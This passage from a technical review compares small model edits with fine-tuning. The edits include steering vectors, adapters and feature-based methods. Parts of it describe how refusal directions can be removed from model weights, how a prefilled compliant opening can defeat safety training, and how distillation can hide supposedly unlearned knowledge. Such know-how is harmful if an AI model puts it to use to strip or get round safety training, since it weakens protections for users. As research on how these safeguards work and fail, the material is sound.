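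Many of the features that Minder and colleagues examined have a clear meaning. One responds strongly to "When were you scared?" and much more weakly to "When are people scared?", so it seems to detect questions about the model itself. Another responds when the user states something false. Several relate to refusal and distinguish between reasons for refusing. One of these responds to an insult against French people but not to a question about building a bomb, while another responds to requests for harmful instructions. Safety training in this model therefore seems to involve more than a single switch for refusal, at least in the middle of the network.

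About 40% of the features specific to the chat model respond mainly to formatting tokens. To test how much these tokens matter, the researchers used the chat model's real activations at the formatting tokens and the base model's everywhere else. This reduced the divergence by at least as much as the upper half of the features had, so about half of the effect on the start of an answer depends on a few tokens that carry no content. The template features in the reasoning adapters were similarly important. A steering vector added evenly at every token would not reproduce this pattern, and an edit applied only at the formatting tokens might work better while changing far fewer positions.

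Crosscoders have trouble with narrower fine-tunes, which change only a few directions, because features that the models share tend to crowd those directions out. *Delta-Crosscoder* adds a loss that favours directions that differ between the models. It found features that caused the new behaviour in models fine-tuned on false facts or harmful examples, among others. Fine-tuning on a single preference dataset may well produce such a narrow change. A feature that is active only in the chat model may still not be a new concept. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept that chat training created from one that the base model already had and the chat model uses in new places.

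## What a remaining gap shows

When a small edit recovers 60% of a fine-tune's effect, the missing 40% may be due to a mechanism that the explanation leaves out. It may also be due to an edit too simple to express a correct explanation, poor training of the edit, data that differ from the fine-tune's, or damage that the edit does to the model's writing. All five lower the same score, so researchers need further measurements to tell them apart.

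Most of these measurements compare the edit with a better one. Let $S_{\text{skyline}}$ be the score of a model retrained on the edit's data with no limit on the size of the change, and let $S_{\text{best}}$ be the highest score that any edit of the chosen form can reach. The residual gap is then

$$1-R = \frac{(S_{\text{fine-tuned}} - S_{\text{skyline}}) + (S_{\text{skyline}} - S_{\text{best}}) + (S_{\text{best}} - S_{\text{edited}})}{S_{\text{fine-tuned}} - S_{\text{base}}}.$$

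The gap between the fine-tuned model and the skyline reflects the data and the training procedure, while the gap between the skyline and the best edit results from keeping the edit small. Any remaining gap is due to the particular edit, which may be badly trained or based on a wrong explanation.

The sparse adapters that Hu, Ward and colleagues fitted to a reasoning model left a 23.5% gap in next-token error. Unrestricted retraining on the same data closed only 1.8 points of it, so the sparse form and its training accounted for very little of the gap. In practice $S_{\text{best}}$ is unknown, because a trained edit shows only that its form can do at least that well. Measurements therefore tend to overstate how much a simple form adds to the gap.

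### Badly chosen and badly trained edits

Researchers can test whether a gap comes from the particular edit by trying other edits of the same form at the same place. Xu and colleagues did this at one layer of Gemma-2-9B-IT, using a personality test for psychopathic tendencies on which the unedited model scored 50%. A steering vector computed as a difference between average activations raised the score to 53%, while a trained vector raised it to 99%. Training a whole weight matrix raised it to 100%. If the weight matrix's gain is taken as the full effect, the computed vector recovered 6% of it and the trained vector 98%. Adding a constant vector was therefore an adequate form of edit, but the computed vector was a poor choice.

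The training objective matters too. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained vectors to make Gemma models work a given concept into their answers. They scored the answers from 0 to 2 on a combination of concept, relevance and fluency. At layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter model, a vector trained to imitate example answers scored 0.788, one trained with a two-sided version of the DPO loss scored 0.217, and one trained with the researchers' own objective, RePS, scored 0.892. Like DPO, RePS uses preference pairs, but it drops the reference model and gives extra weight to wanted answers that the original model was unlikely to give.

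Wu and colleagues suspect that the DPO-like loss did badly because it keeps the model close to its original behaviour, and the original model is very unlikely to mention a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming. Ordinary preference tuning requires less drastic changes, so the same loss may work better there.

A skyline can also be badly trained. On the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, the RePS vector scored 1.269, a rank-4 LoRA adapter 0.982 and another low-rank edit 0.436, although each had 168 tuning runs. The two low-rank edits had more trainable parameters than the vector but scored lower, so they can't serve as skylines for it.

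### Letting the edit grow

If the form of an edit is too restrictive, recovery should rise when researchers relax the restriction and keep everything else the same. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, made this comparison on 11 tasks, such as reasoning step by step or translating without being told to. They took one direction $d$ per layer from a classifier and changed only how much of it they added. In their most flexible version, the amount depends on the current activation:

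$$h' = h + (c\cdot h + c_0)\,d.$$

This edit combines a rank-one update with a constant steering vector, both writing along $d$. Training adjusts $c$ and $c_0$ in each layer, using ten example answers per task. The table gives average accuracy.

| Strength of the added direction | How the researchers set it | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One constant for all layers | Training on example answers | 49.0% | 46.3% |
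| One constant per layer | Training on example answers | 54.3% | 54.0% |
| Depends on the activation | Training on example answers | 86.5% | 83.6% |
| One constant for all layers | Search for the best task score | 65.1% | 73.8% |

Letting the strength vary added about 30 points with the same directions, data and loss. But the last row shows that the constant edits could have done better. Using the same constant in every layer scored 65.1% on Qwen. This is a special case of using one constant per layer, so the best per-layer constants must score at least as high, but the trained ones scored 54.3%. So 11 of the 32 points between the two trained versions on Qwen come from how the researchers chose the constants, and the constant form might explain the other 21.

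A larger edit can also close a gap without supporting the explanation behind the edit. As a negative control, Hsu and colleagues replaced their meaningful directions with random ones. The random directions achieved very little at a constant strength, but with a variable strength they reached 72.4% on Qwen, more than the meaningful directions had reached at a constant strength.

How much the choice of direction mattered depended on the task. Averaged over four models, the variable edit raised accuracy on step-by-step mathematics by 52 points with the meaningful directions and by 50 with random ones. On a task that called for elaborate vocabulary, the gains were 70 and 7 points. The variable edit has about 100,000 trained numbers in Qwen, which seems to be enough to make almost any direction useful for some tasks. A curve of recovery against size therefore needs a random control at every size,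 since random directions that recover little with the smallest edit may recover much more with a larger one.

### Different data and weak targets

An edit may express the right explanation but be computed from the wrong examples. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, computed vectors for 36 writing preferences from answers to short general questions, then applied them while the model wrote emails and summaries. Many preferences came through less clearly in the new tasks. Writing in the second person and using headings transferred badly in both models, while the style of a tweet became stronger.

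Recomputing the vectors from emails and summaries would show whether the original examples caused the gap. If the new vectors worked, a constant vector would be adequate for the task. The measurement may also have contributed to the gap, because the researchers used a different automatic judge and scale in each setting.

A gap can look too small if the fine-tuned model was trained on too little data. In *Toward Preference-Aligned Large Language Models via Residual-Based Model Steering*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2025) introduced PaLRS, which they used to compute a constant vector from 100 preference pairs about mathematics. The vector beat DPO by an average of 10.4% on school mathematics problems, but the DPO models were trained on the same 100 pairs, and DPO normally needs far more. When Wedgwood and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B with DPO on 250 pairs, its score on a conversation benchmark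 fell from 4.39 to 4.10. With about 61,000 pairs, it rose to 5.05. PaLRS is a good way to use a small dataset, but this result doesn't show that a constant vector can replace a full preference fine-tune.

Their results also show how a vector computed from pairs about programming affects the mathematics score, which serves as a control. In OLMo 2, this vector raised the score from 0.75 to 0.78, slightly more than the mathematics vector did. In the smallest Llama model, it lowered the score from 0.34 to 0.31. A gain from the mathematics vector is therefore better evidence of a specific mathematical preference in Llama than in OLMo.

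### Damage to the model's writing

Researchers often have to stop strengthening an edit before it reproduces the whole behaviour, because the text falls apart. Xu and colleagues separate the wanted effect from the damage by using two sensible answers to the same prompt, $A_+$ with the wanted trait and $A_-$ with its opposite:

$$\text{preference} = \log\frac{P(A_+)}{P(A_-)}, \qquad \text{utility} = \log\frac{P(A_+)+P(A_-)}{1-P(A_+)-P(A_-)}.$$

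Suppose the model can give only short answers, and two edits have the following effects.

| Model | $P(A_+)$ | $P(A_-)$ | Preference | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.2 | 0.6 | −1.10 | 1.39 |
| Clean edit | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.10 | 1.39 |
| Damaging edit | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.10 | −0.41 |

Both edits reverse the preference by the same amount and would give the same DPO loss. But the damaging edit also moves half of the probability away from sensible answers.

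This measure of utility is harder to interpret for long answers. A prompt can have many good long answers, so the probabilities of any two add up to almost zero, and utility can fall just because the model words its answer differently. Researchers should therefore also have a judge rate the fluency of the model's answers.

Xu and colleagues found the same pattern for steering vectors, LoRA adapters and direct weight changes. As they strengthened an edit, preference rose in a nearly straight line, then bent and levelled off. Utility was highest close to zero strength and fell in both directions. They think that strong edits push activations out of the region that normal text occupies, where later layers can no longer process them properly. For strength $m$, their model is

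$$\text{preference}(m) = (\alpha m + \beta)\,D(m) + b,$$

where $\alpha$ measures how well the edit lines up with the preference, $\beta$ and $b$ are constants, and $D(m)$ shrinks from 1 towards 0 as the activation leaves the normal region. The formula explained more than 95% of the variation in most cases. With nine adjustable constants in each curve, though, the good fit is only weak evidence for this account of the damage.

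One can check for damage by plotting both recovery and fluency against the edit's strength. If recovery is still rising when fluency starts to fall, damage probably limits the edit. If recovery levels off while the text is still fluent, the gap has another cause. La Cava and Tagarelli varied the strength of their vectors and found that every model got worse when the strength was too high, some at about half the strength that others tolerated. At a well-chosen strength, Llama-3.1-8B's mathematics score rose from 0.72 to 0.82, and its scores on five unrelated benchmarks fell by less than 1% on average.

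Better training can avoid some of the damage. Xu and colleagues added a loss term that keeps both answers likely while another term widens the gap between them. On Gemma, this raised a vector's combined score for concept, instruction-following and fluency from 1.56 to 1.65 out of 2, slightly above the best result for a trained weight matrix.

### Where the edit fails

Once other causes of the gap look unlikely, the examples where an edit fails can show what the explanation is missing. Suppose a fine-tune corrects 100 answers and an edit reproduces 60 of the corrections. The 40 failures give little guidance if they are spread over all kinds of prompt. But if they include all 25 prompts in which the user states something false, the explanation probably lacks whatever the fine-tuned model uses to recognise false statements. The researcher can add that part to the edit and predict which answers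 will change. If only those answers improve, a missing mechanism explains the failures much better than the edit being too weak overall.

Subbiah and colleagues looked for such a pattern in their writing preferences. Bullet points, step-by-step structure and formal or informal tone were among the easiest to produce in both models, while rhyme, screenplay format and conditional sentences were among the hardest. They suggest that a constant vector works best for styles that models often use anyway and that affect the whole text. Rhyme matters mainly at the ends of lines, so an equal push at every token suits it poorly. However, rhetorical questions and words in capitals also appear only in places, and both were easy to produce, so a style's familiarity to the model may matter more than how evenly it is spread through the text.

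### From 11% to 90% on reasoning

Two attempts to reproduce the effect of training on a teacher's reasoning show how much the remaining gap depends on the edit. Venhoff and colleagues recovered about 11% of the effect with a few steering vectors, while Ward, Riechers and Shai recovered between 73% and 90% with rank-one adapters in every layer. By itself, the first result suggests that the teacher's solutions gave the models abilities that their base versions lacked, whereas the second suggests that a simple change is enough. But the studies also differ in almost every other respect.

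| | Steering vectors | Rank-one adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned models | Five published reasoning models, one also trained with reinforcement learning | One model that the researchers trained themselves |
| Place of the edit | One layer, at 12–23% of tokens | Seven matrices in each of 64 layers, at every token |
| Training data for the edit | Points of disagreement in answers cut off at 2,048 tokens | The same 1,000 solutions as the full fine-tune |

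The amount of training to be reproduced also differs. At least one of the published models had learned from 800,000 examples, which can teach a model much more than 1,000 can. So the adapters may have done better because they were more flexible, had the right data or had less to reproduce.

The vectors' low score shows that this set of vectors, trained and triggered in this way, missed most of what those models had gained. The same method recovered 76% of the gain for models trained only with reinforcement learning, so it can work elsewhere. The adapters' high scores show that at least one fine-tune on a teacher's reasoning needs no more than a rank-one change to each matrix. Neither result settles whether imitation adds new abilities, because an adapter could add a new ability or switch on an old one, and vectors could fail to do either.

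To find the reason for the difference, researchers would have to apply both methods to the same fine-tuned model. They could then fill in the steps between the methods by training a vector at one layer, vectors at every layer, a rank-one adapter at one layer and adapters at every layer, all on the same data. If the edits reproduced much more of the effect at one step, that would show which restriction mattered. A gap always depends on which edits the researchers tried, so a claim that small edits can't reproduce a fine-tune has to specify those edits.

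### Does preference tuning need edits that depend on context?

People's preferences depend on the request. A joke may improve a birthday message and spoil a letter of condolence, so a constant push towards humour can't be right for both unless later layers respond to it differently. Wedgwood and colleagues designed an edit called DSPA that takes the prompt into account. It uses two sparse autoencoders, one at an early layer to describe the prompt and one at a later layer to change the answer:

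1. The researchers go through the preference pairs and record which late features are active more often in the preferred answer than in the rejected one. They average these differences separately for each early feature, using the prompts in which it is especially active.
2. For a new prompt, the method takes the 32 most active early features and adds up their records. It selects the 16 late features that these records associate most strongly with rejected answers.
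3. As the model writes, the method weakens those features, but only at tokens where they are already active.

They compared DSPA with DPO on the full set of about 61,000 prompts with paired answers. They also tested a constant vector and a fixed set of features, both derived from the same data. An automatic judge scored the models' conversations on the MT-Bench benchmark. The table shows the scores, with recovery relative to DPO in brackets.

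| Model | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.91 | 4.39 | 4.12 |
| DPO | 4.36 | 5.05 | 5.52 |
| Constant vector | 4.32 (91%) | 4.36 (−5%) | 4.48 (26%) |
| Fixed set of features | 3.49 (−93%) | 4.33 (−9%) | 3.24 (−63%) |
| DSPA | 4.39 (107%) | 5.02 (95%) | 4.86 (53%) |

DSPA did best of the three edits on every model. On Qwen, where DPO made the largest difference, DSPA recovered twice as much of the effect as the constant vector but still left almost half unrecovered. Qwen's results were similar on a second benchmark, AlpacaEval, where DSPA recovered 39% of the effect and the constant vector recovered −5%. On both Gemma models, DPO itself lowered the AlpacaEval score, so there was no improvement to recover. The researchers tuned DPO only lightly, and a stronger DPO model would probably have left a larger gap.

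These results favour edits that depend on context, but they don't rule out constant edits. A negative recovery can't be the best a constant vector can do, because setting its strength to zero would recover 0%. The constant vector was also computed from activation differences, and Xu and colleagues found that trained vectors can do far better than computed ones. DSPA wasn't trained by gradient descent either, but Wedgwood and colleagues chose its settings for the Gemma models partly by MT-Bench scores from a cheaper judge.

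DSPA also depends on the prompt less than its design suggests. In the first turn of the MT-Bench conversations, every feature it weakened was among the 50 that scored lowest when the researchers added up the records for all early features. A language model classed 34 of those 50 as managing the conversation, such as filler phrases and polite openings, compared with 15 of 50 random features. DSPA therefore seems to make mostly general style changes, and some of its advantage may come from acting only where a feature is active.

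The clearest evidence that context matters comes from a task that requires opposite changes in one answer. Hsu and colleagues had models write two versions of a document in a single reply, and steered them to make one version negative and the other positive. None of the 40 constant strengths they tried, of either sign, worked well for both versions, but the variable strength did, using the same directions. However, they tested only one direction per layer. Wang and colleagues had trained a constant vector that made a model take risks only when the prompt contained a trigger, which worked because later attention layers reacted to the trigger. A constant vector trained for the two-version task might use the model's existing knowledge in a similar way.

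Jafari and colleagues' method, MetaSteer, uses DPO to train low-rank adapters in the attention layers on pairs for many concepts at once. The model receives the wanted concept along with each instruction, so the same adapters can have a different effect for each concept. On Gemma-2-9B, MetaSteer's combined score for concept, instruction-following and fluency was 1.52 out of 2, compared with 1.24 for prompting. A stronger effect usually reduces instruction-following, and MetaSteer's score for it fell somewhat, from 1.80 to 1.58. The main comparison didn't include a constant vector.

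For each concept, Jafari and colleagues also compared the adapters' average shift with a constant vector computed from examples. The two matched more closely for changes of language or output format than for changes in how a text develops an argument. This fits the idea that broad changes need less context, but Hsu and colleagues found that variable strength raised translation accuracy from 43% to 65%. Even when the average shift resembles a constant vector, the task may need the shift to vary.

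Preference tuning usually teaches several qualities together, which makes constant vectors harder to use. When Subbiah and colleagues added vectors for two writing preferences at once, each preference showed less strongly in the text, by at least 15 points out of 100 on average, and the methods that best preserved both often made the text incoherent. But adding two constant vectors at the same layer is equivalent to adding one, so a single vector trained on both preferences might work better than the sum of two computed separately.

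Comparisons with fine-tuning also depend on the amount of data. With ten examples per task, the variable-strength edit of Hsu and colleagues beat rank-one LoRA on Qwen by 15 points. With 100 examples, it led by 1 point, and on the smallest Llama model LoRA led by 7 points. These tasks used example answers instead of preference pairs, and the comparison didn't include full fine-tuning.

To test whether preference tuning depends on context, researchers could take one well-trained DPO model and train constant vectors at several layers to match its answers. They would then train context-dependent edits in the same places, with the same data and tuning effort. If the best constant vectors failed on prompts that called for opposite changes, and the context-dependent edits succeeded on them, the gap would be good evidence that the fine-tune itself depends on context.

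## When the behaviour matches but the mechanism does not

An edit can reproduce a fine-tune's behaviour completely and still work differently. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model to refuse requests for dangerous instructions. The fine-tuned model detects a dangerous request in its middle layers, and its later layers produce "I can't help with that." It answers every other request exactly as the base model does. A researcher who knows none of this adds a filter to the base model's output. The filter checks each finished answer for any of 200 English words that are common in the base model's dangerous answers, and replaces the answer with "I can't help with that" if it contains one. On 1,000 test prompts, half of them dangerous, the filtered model gives exactly the same answers as the fine-tuned one. Recovery is 100% on any metric that uses only the finished answers.

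The filter is small and easy to understand, but it would lead the researcher to conclude wrongly that fine-tuning taught the model to check its answers for certain words. The fine-tuned model's behaviour actually depends on what the request means, and is settled before the model writes anything. Other prompts and interventions could reveal this, but the test prompts couldn't, because every dangerous answer happened to contain a listed word and no harmless answer did.

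| New test | Fine-tuned model | Base model with filter |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous request in French | Refuses | Gives the instructions, because the listed words are English |
| A question about nitroglycerin as a heart medicine | Answers | Refuses, if "nitroglycerin" is on the list |
| A dangerous request, with the answer already begun as "Sure, the first step is" | May carry on and comply | Refuses |
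| Reading off the probabilities for the first word | "I" is almost certain | Same as in the base model |
| Removing the middle layers' representation of danger | Stops refusing | Goes on refusing |

Qi and colleagues found that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a response. This suggests that once an answer has already begun, the filter will be stricter than the model it imitates.

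A steering vector or a rank-one update has far less freedom than a filter, so it is less likely to match a fine-tuned model by accident. But as with a filter, a match on a set of prompts rules out only explanations that predict different answers on those prompts.

### Equal outputs from different weights

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) created a real case similar to the filter. They trained a small language model on equal parts English and Korean, and a second model, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's next-token probabilities on text in both languages, until the difference was almost zero. After this, neither model's outputs showed knowledge of Korean.

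When the researchers trained both models on Korean for 500 steps, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle. A third model, trained from random weights to imitate the same oracle, learned about as slowly as the oracle. Imitating the oracle had therefore hidden the bilingual model's Korean without removing it. The researchers found the same pattern at every learning rate they tried, and with models that had learned multiplication and division instead of Korean.

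Adapters and full fine-tuning can also reach equal scores with different weights. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, split each weight matrix into rank-one pieces before and after training. Full fine-tuning left the directions of the largest pieces much as they were. LoRA added large new pieces whose directions resembled none of the old ones, which the researchers called intruder dimensions. With $x_i$ for the directions in the original matrix and $y$ for one in the trained matrix, $y$ is an intruder if

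$$\max_i \cos(y, x_i) < \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a threshold that the researchers varied.

The researchers trained RoBERTa, a small text classifier, on six tasks, and LoRA and full fine-tuning reached equivalent accuracy. After a single task, LoRA had usually forgotten less of what the model learned in pretraining. But when the model learned the six tasks one after another, LoRA lost its performance on earlier tasks much faster, as intruder dimensions accumulated. The score on the first task did not predict this faster forgetting.

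To check that the intruders caused the forgetting, they shrank the largest one in each matrix. In a LLaMA2-7B model trained on mathematics, reducing these pieces to 30% of their size removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Shrinking pretrained pieces of similar size made forgetting worse. So the most visible difference between the two kinds of weights had a large effect on how much the model forgot but little effect on its new task. The difference also depends on the adapter's size, since the intruders were gone at rank 2,048. *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration* later found a structural difference after reinforcement learning too.

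### Refusal returned but the edit stayed

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, began with an edit and asked whether later training reversed it. They took five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and found the direction $d$ associated with refusal. They then changed every matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream so that it wrote less along $d$, or nothing at all:

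$$W' = W - a\,d\,d^\top W, \qquad 0 < a \le 1.$$

In a separate edit, they strengthened a direction that made answers shorter. They then trained the edited models further, either on example answers or by reinforcement learning from a reward model. Both kinds of training used ordinary data that they hadn't chosen to undo the edits.

To see how much of the edit remained in the weights, they measured how strongly the matrices could write along $d$ again:

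$$\rho = \frac{\lVert d^\top W_{\text{trained}}\rVert - \lVert d^\top W_{\text{edited}}\rVert}{\lVert d^\top W_{\text{original}}\rVert - \lVert d^\top W_{\text{edited}}\rVert}.$$

A value of 0 means the edit is intact, and 1 means the original strength has returned. The table gives averages over the five models.

| | Original | Edited | Edited, then example answers | Edited, then reinforcement learning |
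|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| $\rho$ for the refusal edit | – | 0 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Answer length in tokens | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |
| $\rho$ for the length edit | – | 0 | 0.04% | 0.01% |

Training on example answers cancelled 69% of the refusal edit's effect on behaviour, averaged over the models, although only about 0.1% of those examples were refusals. Yet $\rho$ averaged 0.4% over all 20 training runs and never reached 2%, and the share of the whole weight edit that training reversed averaged 0.09%. Training therefore counteracted most of the edit's effect while leaving the edit itself almost intact in the weights, so checking only the behaviour or only the weights would be misleading.

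The weight measurements don't establish Glass and colleagues' conclusion that the refusals came back by some other route, though it may be right. A small change can restore a signal if it points in the right direction. The vector $r = d^\top W$ determines which inputs make the matrix $W$ write along $d$. Suppose $r$ originally has a length of 100, but only 1 unit of it responds to whatever distinguishes dangerous requests. The edit sets $r$ to zero. If training then adds a new $r$ of length 1 that responds only to that difference, the whole refusal signal along $d$ returns. In this example, $\rho$ is 1% and the cosine similarity between the old and new $r$ is 0.01. The measured values were similar. After training on example answers, $\rho$ was 1.0% for the refusal edit and the average cosine similarity was 0.07. Training had also changed the weights along the edited direction 2.9 times as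 much as along random ones.

Removing $d$ again after the training would settle the question. If the models then stopped refusing, that would show they still used the old direction. Glass and colleagues expect the models to keep refusing, but they didn't run this test or identify the new mechanism.

### Edits that work in the wrong place

Researchers often treat a successful edit as evidence that they have found where a model does something, but studies since 2023 have shown how easily this reasoning can go wrong. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes steering as a causal test of this kind. If pushing activations along a direction consistently changes a behaviour, that is evidence that the corresponding representation influences it.

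The first concerned facts such as the city in which a landmark stands. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tried to locate 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. They corrupted the subject's name with random noise, restored the original activations in a few layers at a time, and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer. They then replaced each fact with a false one using ROME, a method that makes a rank-one update to one MLP layer. If the first procedure finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best in the layers it identifies.

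Edits did not work better where the model appeared to carry the fact. At layer 6, the usual place for such edits, the correlation between the fact's measured presence there and editing success was −0.13. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the location of the fact raised this only to 94.8%. This may partly be because ROME left little variation to explain, with average scores above 96% in every layer tested except the last. But with other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact, the fact's location still never explained more than another 3.2% of the variation. The researchers concluded that finding where a model carries a fact is a separate question from finding where best to change it.

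Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, proposed a mechanism for such results and illustrated it with a network of three hidden units. For an input $x$, the units hold $(x, 0, x)$ and the output is

$$y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x.$$

The first unit has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero, so the output depends only on the third. If we run the network on 1, the hidden units are $(1, 0, 1)$. If we then patch in the value from an input of 5, but only along the direction $(1, 1, 0)$, they become $(3, 2, 1)$ and the output becomes $2\cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. This is the output we would get by replacing the input, although the patch left the third unit unchanged. The patch used the difference between the inputs in the first unit to change the second unit, which then changed the output. The network itself never uses this path.

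They found a similar path in GPT-2 Small. If a sentence mentions Mary and John and then begins to describe John giving something to someone, the model predicts "Mary" next. It does this using the order in which the two names first appear. The researchers trained one direction in an MLP layer and one in the residual stream to carry this information, then patched each from a sentence with the names in the opposite order. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's margin for the right name. A reduction above 100% means the model on average preferred the wrong name.

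| Place | One trained direction | Same direction, without the part that later components ignore | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP layer | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three patches work. In the MLP layer, the effect depends mostly on a part of the direction that can't affect the output on its own, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthens the right answer.

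Makelov and colleagues also showed that a ROME edit is roughly equivalent to an intervention along one such direction. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the output, the edits stopped working. A rank-one edit can therefore succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact, which would explain what Hase and colleagues found.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who had developed the method for training these directions, disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They applied the same check to the third hidden unit of the small network, which actually produces the output. Removing the part of that direction that doesn't affect the output reduces the patched result from 5 to 1.8, so the check also rejects the correct unit. Makelov and colleagues had noted that the labels in this network are somewhat arbitrary, because a rotation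 of the hidden units swaps their roles. Wu, Geiger and colleagues also point out that the MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They also object that the experiments on facts trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so it would probably not work for any others.

The reply shows that one shouldn't rely on the check alone, but it doesn't explain away the GPT-2 result, because the comparison with the whole layer doesn't depend on the check. The two sides also agree more than their papers' titles suggest. When Wu, Geiger and colleagues repeated the search, they too found the names' order in the residual stream and hardly any trace of it in the MLP layer. They dispute whether a patch has succeeded if it moves the margin by nearly half but seldom changes the answer.

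Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied this problem in preference training. They trained Alpaca-7B to prefer truthful answers to untruthful ones, using a loss closely related to DPO's. They then used probes to choose the 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads whose activations best distinguished the two kinds of answer. Steering these heads with vectors computed from average activations worked much better than steering random heads, which seemed to confirm that the chosen heads were special.

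The researchers then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. Editing the 16 chosen heads made the model about as truthful and informative as training all the heads. So did editing 16 random heads, including the same random heads that had seemed useless before. The researchers also tried 24 random heads one at a time, and 5 of them, none with a high probe score, did as well as full training. A small edit in any of many places can thus match a preference fine-tune, so its success in one place is hardly any evidence that the fine-tune acted there. The chosen heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, so they may have some role in how the model ranks given answers.

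### Different vectors, shared circuits

Conversely, edits that look different can work in the same way. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, obtained refusal vectors for two small models in three ways: from differences between average activations, by training on example answers, and by training on preference pairs. They added all three at the same layer. The vectors' pairwise cosine similarities were only 0.10 to 0.42.

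The researchers then looked for each vector's circuit, the set of connections between attention heads, MLPs and the output through which the vector acts. They ranked the connections by importance and tested a circuit by steering the model while holding all connections outside it at their unsteered values. In Gemma 2 2B, about 900 of 8,790 connections were enough to recover 85% of the effect of the vector computed from averages.

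The researchers compared the circuits of different vectors and found that about 90% or more of the smaller circuit also belonged to the larger one. Two circuits can share most of their connections and still differ in the important ones, so the researchers also steered with one vector while letting it act only through the circuit found for another. Most of the effect remained in every combination, while random circuits of twice the size recovered less than 10% of it. The vectors therefore work in largely the same way. The dissimilar vectors that Wang, Engels and colleagues got from different random starting points may also have worked alike.

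The shared circuit acts mainly on what attention heads copy, not on where they attend. Holding all attention patterns at their unsteered values weakened steering by 8.8% on average, whereas holding the copied information fixed weakened it by 64%. The result covers only refusal, with each model steered at a single layer, and there may be only one good way to produce a refusal from that layer. Sinii and colleagues compared vectors at different layers and found that similar gains in reasoning came from different mechanisms. Cheng and colleagues compared steered models only with each other, so their results don't show whether a model fine-tuned to refuse uses the same circuit.

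### Stronger tests

Researchers found each of these cases by measuring more than the original score. Five kinds of measurement are especially useful once a small edit matches a fine-tuned model.

| Test | What a pass makes unlikely | How a wrong explanation could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| New kinds of prompt | A shortcut that works only on the original kind | The shortcut happens to work on the new kind too |
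| Comparing internal states | An edit that reaches the same answers by its own route | The states agree on average but differ where it matters |
| Removing the proposed mechanism from the fine-tuned model | A mechanism that can produce the behaviour but that the fine-tune doesn't use | The removal would suppress the behaviour whatever its cause |
| Training both models further | Different abilities behind the same answers | Two different mechanisms respond alike to that training |
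| Predicting results in advance | An explanation adjusted to fit the results | A rival explanation makes the same predictions |

New prompts are most useful when they differ from the old ones in a way that could distinguish between two explanations. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) gives one reason why an edit that matches the fine-tune on the old prompts may not match it on such new ones. A layer adds its result $F(x)$ to the residual stream $x$. Training the layer's weights changes only $F(x)$, while steering after the layer changes the sum $x + F(x)$. Suppose that $F(x)$ equals $x$ on all the test prompts. Training that doubles $F(x)$ then gives $x + 2x = 3x$, and an edit that multiplies the sum by 1.5 also gives $3x$. On a new prompt where $F(x)$ is zero, the trained layer gives $x$, but the edited one gives $1.5x$.

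Researchers can compare internal states with or without making an edit. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) studies models that pick up a trait, such as a fondness for something, from number sequences written by a teacher model that has it. During training, the student's activations shifted more and more in the direction of the teacher's steering vector for that trait. In students trained on numbers from a neutral teacher, the similarity stayed at about 0.1. This control is good evidence that training produced that particular direction, because it shows that not just any training on numbers would have done so. Hu, Ward and colleagues made a stricter comparison by replacing layers of a reasoning model with their edited ones and checking its predictions. But a mismatch at one layer isn't enough to reject an explanation, since Cheng and colleagues found that quite different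 vectors can act through the same later components.

Removing the proposed mechanism from the fine-tuned model tests whether that model depends on it. The output filter would fail this test, because the fine-tuned model has no word check to remove. However, removing a mechanism that the model does use may have little effect if the model has a spare, as the redundancy in CLIP showed. A positive result can mislead too, since removing a general representation of danger would stop every refusal, including those unrelated to the fine-tune. A stricter test could adapt the circuit swap by finding the circuit that an edit uses in the base model, then running the fine-tuned model with everything outside that circuit held at base-model values. If the new behaviour survived, but was lost when a random circuit of the same size was used instead, the edited and fine-tuned models would very probably share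 a mechanism.

Further training can reveal behaviour that a model has kept but doesn't show. A researcher could train an edited model and a fine-tuned model on the same examples that reward the old behaviour, and compare how quickly it returns. But learning speed also depends on things such as the size of the weights, so two models with the same mechanism could learn at different speeds, and a difference is hard to interpret without a comparison model. Lee, Foote and colleagues included one that had the same outputs but had never learned Korean.

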